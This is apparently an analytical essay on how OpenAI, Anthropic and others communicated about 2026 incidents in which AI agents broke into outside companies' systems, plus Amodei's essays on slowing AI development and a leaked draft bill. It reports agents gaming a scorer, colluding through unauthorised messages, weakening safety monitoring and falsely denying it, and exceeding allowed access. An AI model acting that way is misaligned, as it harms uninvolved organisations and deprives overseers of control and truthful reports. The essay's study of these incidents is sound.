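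A week later, OpenAI added an update of seven bullet points. It said that the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Fortune (2026) compared this update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published at about the same time. In early August, OpenAI staff gave many more details at the Black Hat security conference, including that the trouble had begun in May.

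OpenAI published the fullest account on 26 August, in a 37-page technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the post, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The phrase is generous to OpenAI, because a warning shot is meant to miss and the incident hit a company that had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI also used the phrase to broaden the discussion beyond its own models, adding that many other developers' models would soon be able to do the same.

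Even so, OpenAI admitted a good deal about its own role. Its employees had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. OpenAI's post illustrates this problem with the same boat-racing game that Anthropic's Jack Clark described in his essay on fear.

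OpenAI admitted that it already had software that reads the reasoning its models write down as they work, but had not run it on this test. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This admission could count for or against OpenAI, because it suggests that the problem can be fixed but also that the company had much of the fix available and didn't use it. In Coombs's terms, OpenAI had moved from describing an accident to admitting a preventable failure.

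OpenAI also paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and delayed its next model, Astra. These steps are costly signals if the company would otherwise have gone ahead. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay OpenAI chose and how much it needed anyway to repair its systems.

In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of other misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers the first batch and the new internal process for reporting problems. By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

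Australia's government also complained about delay. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government was not told until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A company may give late notice because it hid a failure or because it did not notice the failure sooner. The "critical" cases suggest that slow detection was at least part of OpenAI's problem.

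On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the behavior might be "benign" persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. That admission is more believable than a reassuring theory would have been, because it makes OpenAI look less in control of its technology.

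Publishing a list like this earns OpenAI some credit for candour, but it also creates a public record of repeated failures. According to Coombs, such a record makes people blame an organisation more for the next failure. A competitor that looks for failures less carefully, or publishes fewer of them, has a cleaner public record.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

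The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account. In July, OpenAI had written that all the evidence showed models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. But the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This is more worrying than stealing answers, because the agents were trying to defeat the system that judged them. However, Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's August account also described the agents' interest in the scorer, although it still listed looking up solutions as a main cause.

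The investigation was narrow. The three researchers, who took no fee, spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied a single week in July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs or the agents' later break-in to its internal systems. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

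Their report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did that week, but not its estimate that better monitoring would have caught them. METR depends on companies continuing to invite it in, whereas crash investigators in the United States have legal powers to obtain evidence and can publish without an airline's permission. According to The Decoder, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own findings.

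### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. TechSpot reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, a company that ran fewer tests might never have seen a break-in.

Anthropic announced the result on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other AI developers to do similar reviews. Claude's instructions had said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic appears to have been the first to disclose these break-ins. According to the research on stealing thunder, that should have earned it more trust than OpenAI got.

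Some readers instead saw Anthropic's disclosure as a tactic. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly summed up the message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Like the opposing lawyer in the 2003 experiment, he was telling the audience why the speaker might have gone first. People who read Anthropic's risk essays as product promotion have the same suspicion. But customers have little reason to be impressed by a supplier that failed to notice its own product breaking into other companies.

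Anthropic was not always the first to report an incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection could not explain the actions. Anthropic discussed the case on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

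On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident of its own. The company now judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this contradicts the July explanation. A milder reading is that the July explanation was incomplete. The faulty connection explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it kept going despite signs that they were real.

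| | OpenAI on Hugging Face | Anthropic on its test incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke first | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI identified its own agents | Anthropic, for four incidents; the UK AI Security Institute, for a fifth |
| Speed | One day after finding out, and about a week after the attack peaked | Three incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure; a fourth in September |
| Detail | A short statement in July; a 37-page report in August | A post on three incidents in July; a fuller assessment in September |
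| Admission of fault | Missed warnings, unused monitoring and training that rewarded cheating | At first a faulty setup; later a "failure of operational security" and reckless behaviour by its models |
| Outside checking | METR and Redwood, for six days on a narrow set of questions | An agreement with METR for eight weeks, with wider access to records and staff |

Both companies admitted more in their later statements than in their first ones, which is a good reason not to rely much on a company's explanation in the first week. The companies were not necessarily hiding something, because an investigation takes time. As written, Anthropic's agreement with METR was better than OpenAI's, since it covered records from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information.

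Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test. Google followed in September, when The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. By then it was no longer surprising that a leading developer's models had done this. Speaking later probably drew less criticism, but gave the public less new information. The four cases make it harder for any of these companies to call its own failure a freak accident.

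### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or give specific reasons.

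The three researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Each had a different story:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she reported it within minutes.
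- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to people. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

The fired OpenAI safety researchers denied leaking a story about Astra to The Information. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

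The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, so Korbak may have broken a rule as OpenAI understood it while doing what he thought his job required. OpenAI may also have had legal reasons for not discussing former employees in public. But without specifics, readers had to trust OpenAI just after it had dismissed the person who helped outsiders check its account.

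The dismissals also cast doubt on Altman's 12 September commitment that OpenAI would bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with employee-like access. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit METR's access. Embedded evaluators are also much less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them.

### Whether outsiders changed how people read the statements

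Outside reports let journalists compare OpenAI's account with others. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to get the test answers, which was also OpenAI's first explanation. By late August, Forlini could compare three reports and point out what OpenAI's left out, such as the instructions the company gave the agents.

In their letter, the researchers listed the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors among their "proudest achievements". This is good evidence for the August account because they had strong reasons to criticise OpenAI. But they also gave readers reason to doubt that the company would be as open about the next incident.

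Some politicians had already stopped relying on the company's assurances. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Others drew lessons for the whole industry. Dario Amodei, for example, cited the Hugging Face attack in arguing for slower development.

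These reactions come from reporters and legislators who follow AI closely. Nobody appears to have measured whether the dismissals or METR's findings changed the wider public's view of OpenAI. Their effect would also be hard to separate from that of the incidents, which OpenAI kept disclosing throughout the autumn.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

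The lawsuit shows why a company's lawyers may resist the apology that crisis researchers recommend. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a post the same day it wrote that they "should have". The wording in the post is the better apology, but it is more useful to a state trying to prove that OpenAI ought to have seen the attack coming.

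## Amodei's essays on slowing AI development, 2026

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei asked lawmakers for little more than disclosure rules and limits on chip sales to China. He published three more essays between June and November, each calling for stricter measures than the last. By 30 November he wanted the US government to have the power to stop a company from training a model, and Anthropic had already postponed training its next one. He announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's record stock market debut, so readers had reason to ask why the company had postponed the training.

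### From disclosure to a slowdown

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 11 June. He compared lawmakers' slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have missed them. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, showed that the dangers had arrived.

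Amodei wanted governments to regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release over those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. He thought AI might "perhaps relatively soon" need to be regulated more strictly, like nuclear material, but he did not want to ask for that yet.

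The day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the essay provoked the order, though it does suggest that the executive branch can act quickly.

Three months later, Amodei decided that testing was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress at Anthropic and elsewhere since about the summer.

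His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The damage was small, but he thought a group of agents with the same faults and more skill could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also mentioned Anthropic's own incidents, which he called less severe.

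Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. Models were then so weak that studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models could teach researchers a great deal, and he believed an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. He did not use "pacing" to mean halting.

Amodei's plan had three steps. The last column of the table draws on his November essay and Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

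| Step | Who has to act | Progress by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company; Anthropic committed alone | METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside Anthropic |
| Shared safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | Amodei was proposing a US law |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Governments | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

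Only the first step required Anthropic to give anything up if others didn't join in. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He added that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back can break antitrust law.

The first step did address a weakness that Amodei admitted. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) thought this was the most useful line in the essay (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

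### What Anthropic did on its own

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. They would have to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could block the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities.

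Amodei also described steps Anthropic was already taking without a law requiring them. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The table sorts them by the four kinds of costly signal, which differ mainly in when the company bears the burden.

| Anthropic's step | Kind of signal | What limits the cost |
|---|---|---|
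| Delaying its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks | Sunk cost, partly reducible | Smaller-scale research continues |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones | Installment cost | Anthropic can end the experiment; safety research is exempt |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Installment cost | Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough |
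| Moving dozens of technical staff, and then over 100 more, to safety and security | Installment cost, partly reducible | Safer and better protected models are also better products |
| Admitting embedded evaluators | Tied hands in September; installment cost once they started work | Anthropic can withdraw access |

The pretraining delay is probably the most convincing of these, because the company can't recover all of the lost time. In a footnote reported by Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei said the continuing research would make up "some (but far from all)" of that time. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. That constrains the company slightly, since reporters can ask in January what has improved.

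The staff moves are harder to judge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the people moved came mainly from the teams that make models more capable, and that the second group included several senior leaders. Taking them off that work is a real sacrifice. But much of their new work is security, which any company with valuable secrets would want. Parekh reported that Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

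Outsiders cannot easily check whether the delay changed anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages of training them. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake delay announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish what they found.

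A third commenter said that OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less ground than it would have in a normal year, which makes the signal a little weaker.

Anthropic's six-week delay applied to a model it had not begun to pretrain, and its pause on releases was a separate step with no fixed length. Many people will have heard a more dramatic version. Fortune's headline said Anthropic had paused the release of its next model, and Johnson described the six weeks in the same way. A reader who saw only the headlines might have thought that Anthropic was holding back a finished model because it was too dangerous, which is better publicity for the company than a delay in starting training.

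### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the American lead over China, and a larger share of any lead Anthropic has over OpenAI or Google.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, used a model to estimate a far smaller effect, with the delay pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The figure is low largely because Anthropic's staff can keep finding better methods in December and use them when pretraining starts.

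The two figures are compatible because Amodei was describing what Anthropic gave up relative to its rivals, while Lifland was estimating how much time everyone gained. Amodei's figure matters more for judging whether Anthropic is sincere, since a company can give up a lot and still achieve little, while Lifland's matters more for judging whether the delay makes anyone safer.

Lifland's estimate is a problem for Amodei's safety case, because his September argument depended on gaining a year or two. His better defence is that this delay had a narrower purpose. Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Six weeks of that work could be useful even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days.

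The 14-day wait impressed Lifland more, though it sounds like the smaller concession. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later in the group's model, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the same milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges. The projection for the legal wait also assumes that it would apply to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities.

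Lifland also disagreed with Amodei about how a law should slow companies down. Lifland's group wants to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Johnson reported that Amodei was open to this but preferred to block models that lacked matching safeguards, because companies would then have a reason to build safer ones. That reason is sensible, but a company confident in its own safeguards would also prefer this option, since a cap would restrict Anthropic however careful it was.

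### Agreement from rivals and two critics

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Sam Altman endorsed the September essay the day it appeared and made the same promise about evaluators. According to Parekh, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax.

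Amodei, Altman and Musk rarely agree, but agreeing was easy in this case. Altman matched the one step Anthropic had already taken, and the other two steps would not bind anyone until governments acted. Rivals also stood to gain if Anthropic, which many people thought was ahead, followed its own advice.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology leaders' manifestos, gave the most detailed criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He wrote that the proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them whenever they hindered the company. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could never be aligned.

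Karpf's best example was the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that banks take those supervisors seriously because the government that sends them can impose huge fines. He thought Anthropic's evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. In his view, they would sit beside far better-paid colleagues, and many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

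This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, but Karpf went too far when he wrote that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, and in September he called on governments to make other companies admit evaluators too. Karpf's criticism fits Anthropic's current arrangement better than the one Amodei wants Congress to create.

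In *Some of All Fears* (2026), technology commentator Andrew Sharp objected to the warnings themselves. He granted that Amodei and his peers were sincere but called it "ridiculous and irresponsible" to talk about technology and humanity as they did. People busy with jobs and families, he wrote, were hearing that agents had formed a conspiracy, and they were understandably frightened. He thought the experts had forgotten how many obstacles a hostile AI would face, including the difficulty of making biological weapons, banks' offline backups and the number of people needed to launch a nuclear missile.

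Sharp also listed Amodei's earlier alarms. In 2019, Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI thought GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release, though it was very weak by later standards. In 2025, he warned about entry-level jobs and forecast 20% unemployment. He has also put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

The GPT-2 example is fair. The jobs warning still has time to come true, and no single event short of a catastrophe could confirm or refute a 10% to 25% chance, so Sharp's complaint that such fears are unfalsifiable is partly right. The botnet warning is partly testable because it has a date. If agents still can't do anything like that by September 2027, Amodei will have been too alarmed about the timing, although he wrote only that he worried they might be able to.

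Sharp dismissed the Hugging Face attack partly because it did so little damage. Amodei had already answered that the agents' motives were the problem and that later agents would be more capable. Amodei has the better argument here, because investigating a near miss before anyone gets hurt is sensible. But his answer doesn't help Sharp's frightened readers, who can't do much about AI agents and heard about them from the people building them.

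### The Center for AI Safety's statement

By November, Anthropic was also losing the support of people who shared its fears. Shortly before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said in a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the coalition accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

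The signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic. That mix makes the statement less useful as a guide to what the company should do, but also harder to dismiss as the view of one faction.

On the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

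There was good evidence for the charge of racing. Anthropic had invited METR to look at its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from the help of AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei had asked the industry to slow down less than two months before METR published this estimate. Karpf's comparison with Enron fits the episode only in part. METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic, whereas Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was not known for doing that to its clients. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

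Nolan presented the waiting period in Part 2 as an attempt to answer some of these concerns. Amodei also replied more directly to the charge of hypocrisy in the essay, writing that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" meant setting an example that others would copy, not building safe AI before someone else built unsafe AI. He admitted that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

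The experiments on hypocrisy suggest that Amodei was wise to admit this. His admission in January was general, but in September he wrote that self-improvement was under way at Anthropic, and in November that leading the race speeds it up. Both times, he admitted to doing what he was condemning. These later admissions may have come too late to help much, because the protesters had already made the accusation by late November.

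Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic was running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and encouraging its rivals to join both. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough, which makes this a bad trade-off in his view. But he agreed with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies that obey safety rules should still be liable for harm.

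### Are the warnings a sales strategy?

People who think the warnings are financially motivated disagree about how companies would profit from them. The blogger Scott Alexander described three versions of the argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In the first, the warnings are advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In the second, they distract the public from harms such as plagiarism, although experiments have found that headlines about catastrophe don't make people worry less about present harms. In the third, companies want rules that only large companies can meet, as David Sacks alleged about Anthropic in 2025.

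Alexander called all these stories "clearly false". He co-wrote a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe, so he is not neutral, but he made a serious case.

Alexander's first argument is that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. He also cited people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio campaign about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander counted Hinton as independent of the big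 companies, which is slightly generous because Hinton worked at Google until 2023, though he left so he could speak.

The survey is good evidence that the fear is widespread among people who understand the technology, but weaker evidence about why a company publishes an essay. A company can be right about a danger and still mention it to sell its product.

Alexander's second argument addresses that gap. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser for OpenAI. Hedley outlined a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman could not see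 how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors.

This is the strongest evidence in Alexander's essay. It shows that Amodei's fears are older than his company, and the plan that Hedley outlined looks a lot like the second and third steps of September 2026. Nobody could have designed that plan to benefit Anthropic, which did not exist until 2021. But the evidence concerns Amodei personally. A company's communications staff, lawyers and investors also influence what it publishes and when, and they may have other reasons for liking a founder's sincere opinions.

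The third argument, that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", is well supported. Anthropic's warnings helped turn the Trump administration against it, and critics in the industry blame such warnings for the public's growing dislike of AI. A company that wanted only to impress customers could describe how well its model writes code without warning that the technology might kill them.

But a strategy that is bad for an industry can still benefit one company. Even Anthropic's critics accept that corporate buyers and investors take its warnings as a sign of care. Amodei also wrote that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His account is fairly direct evidence that Anthropic's reputation for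 safety helps it hire.

Amodei wants safety to attract so many good employees and customers that every company finds it worthwhile, whatever its leaders believe. The better this strategy works, the less Anthropic's costly safety measures show about his motives. He could reasonably answer that he cares more about what his rivals do than about what people think of him.

### The share sale

The best reply to Alexander is Karpf's point that in September Amodei was worried enough to ask the whole industry to slow down but "not worried enough to delay going public". At the time, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. The share sale in November raised $81 billion, and the company now has public shareholders who expect it to grow.

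Amodei's consistent answer is that Anthropic can influence other companies only while it is at the frontier, and that staying there is expensive. Going public is therefore compatible with sincerity, but it does show how he ranks his concerns when they conflict. The new shareholders will also make the next delay harder.

Part 2 raised a different suspicion because Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 the day it came out. A Korean market report, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), put the one-day gain at $190 billion. Some analysts thought the safety measures had made investors trust the company more.

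The same report mentioned other likely causes. The week before, the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83, which attracted bargain hunters, and other AI shares also rose that day. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, a striking demonstration of its models' abilities. Nobody can separate the essay's effect from these other causes.

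The order of events doesn't fit a scheme to raise money either. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after selling $81 billion of shares. If it had expected investors to reward a delay, it would have announced it before the sale. The rise means the delay probably hurt shareholders less than "very substantial" suggests. But Amodei took a risk when he published the essay, since investors might easily have concluded that Anthropic was falling behind.

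### Sincere beliefs and convenient remedies

Alexander's arguments work well against the claim that executives don't believe their warnings, but they are much weaker against Karpf, who thinks Amodei believes every word. A sincere person can still prefer solutions that suit his company, often without noticing, and a record of sincere worry since 2013 doesn't rule that out. Testing Karpf's claim that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic" requires going through them.

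Some of the proposals clearly serve Anthropic's interests. A law requiring embedded evaluators would hold rivals to a condition Anthropic already accepts. Tighter limits on selling chips to China would also cost Anthropic very little.

The proposed waiting period would have mixed effects. It would last 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic is trying out, and would most hurt the companies whose AI contributes most to their research. By METR's estimate, Anthropic is one of them. The wait would also make it harder for a second-place company to catch up quickly.

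Other proposals go against Anthropic's interest. In Part 2, Amodei opposed a federal law that would stop most states from setting stricter rules, and he argued that companies should stay liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. Most large companies would ask for the opposite on both points. The first position was hard to reconcile with a draft Anthropic bill that had leaked that autumn, which would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

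So Karpf was wrong to say "all", at least by the end of November, but he was right that readers should check each proposal separately rather than judge the plan by its author's sincerity. Mowshowitz had taken a similar view of Anthropic's conduct in October, writing that the company sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times is deeply disappointing.

It is too early to judge Karpf's other prediction, that Amodei will revise his proposals when they hinder Anthropic. The 14-day wait should test it, because the company will have to decide with each new frontier model whether to keep waiting while its rivals do not.

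## Anthropic's leaked draft bill and share prospectus, 2026

In autumn 2026, while Amodei was asking the public to support slower AI development, Anthropic staff gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law, and the company prepared a share prospectus for potential investors. Politico published the draft law on 16 October, and the prospectus followed on 26 October. Private lobbying seldom leaves this much evidence, so the leak let outsiders compare Anthropic's private requests with its essays.

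### What the draft bill contained

The draft grew out of a policy framework Anthropic published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as an attempt to set the terms of a debate already under way. Congress was then negotiating a deal that would trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation.

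According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft let the government block a model's release or use only in narrow cases. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

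Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

Anthropic at first stood by the text. A spokesperson said it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

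### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives already had a bill on the same subject. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

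The table's column on Anthropic's draft relies on press reports, including Huxiu's Chinese analysis, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026). The other column comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm justifies blocking a model? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
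| How close must the danger be? | Foreseeable and imminent | Present or impending |
| What can cause it? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Also chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by a model acting without human oversight |
| Who blocks the model? | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a full finding |
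| Can other federal agencies block it? | No | Not over imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who can be an evaluator? | Organisations that certify themselves | Organisations with a government licence |
| When must evaluators report imminent danger? | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
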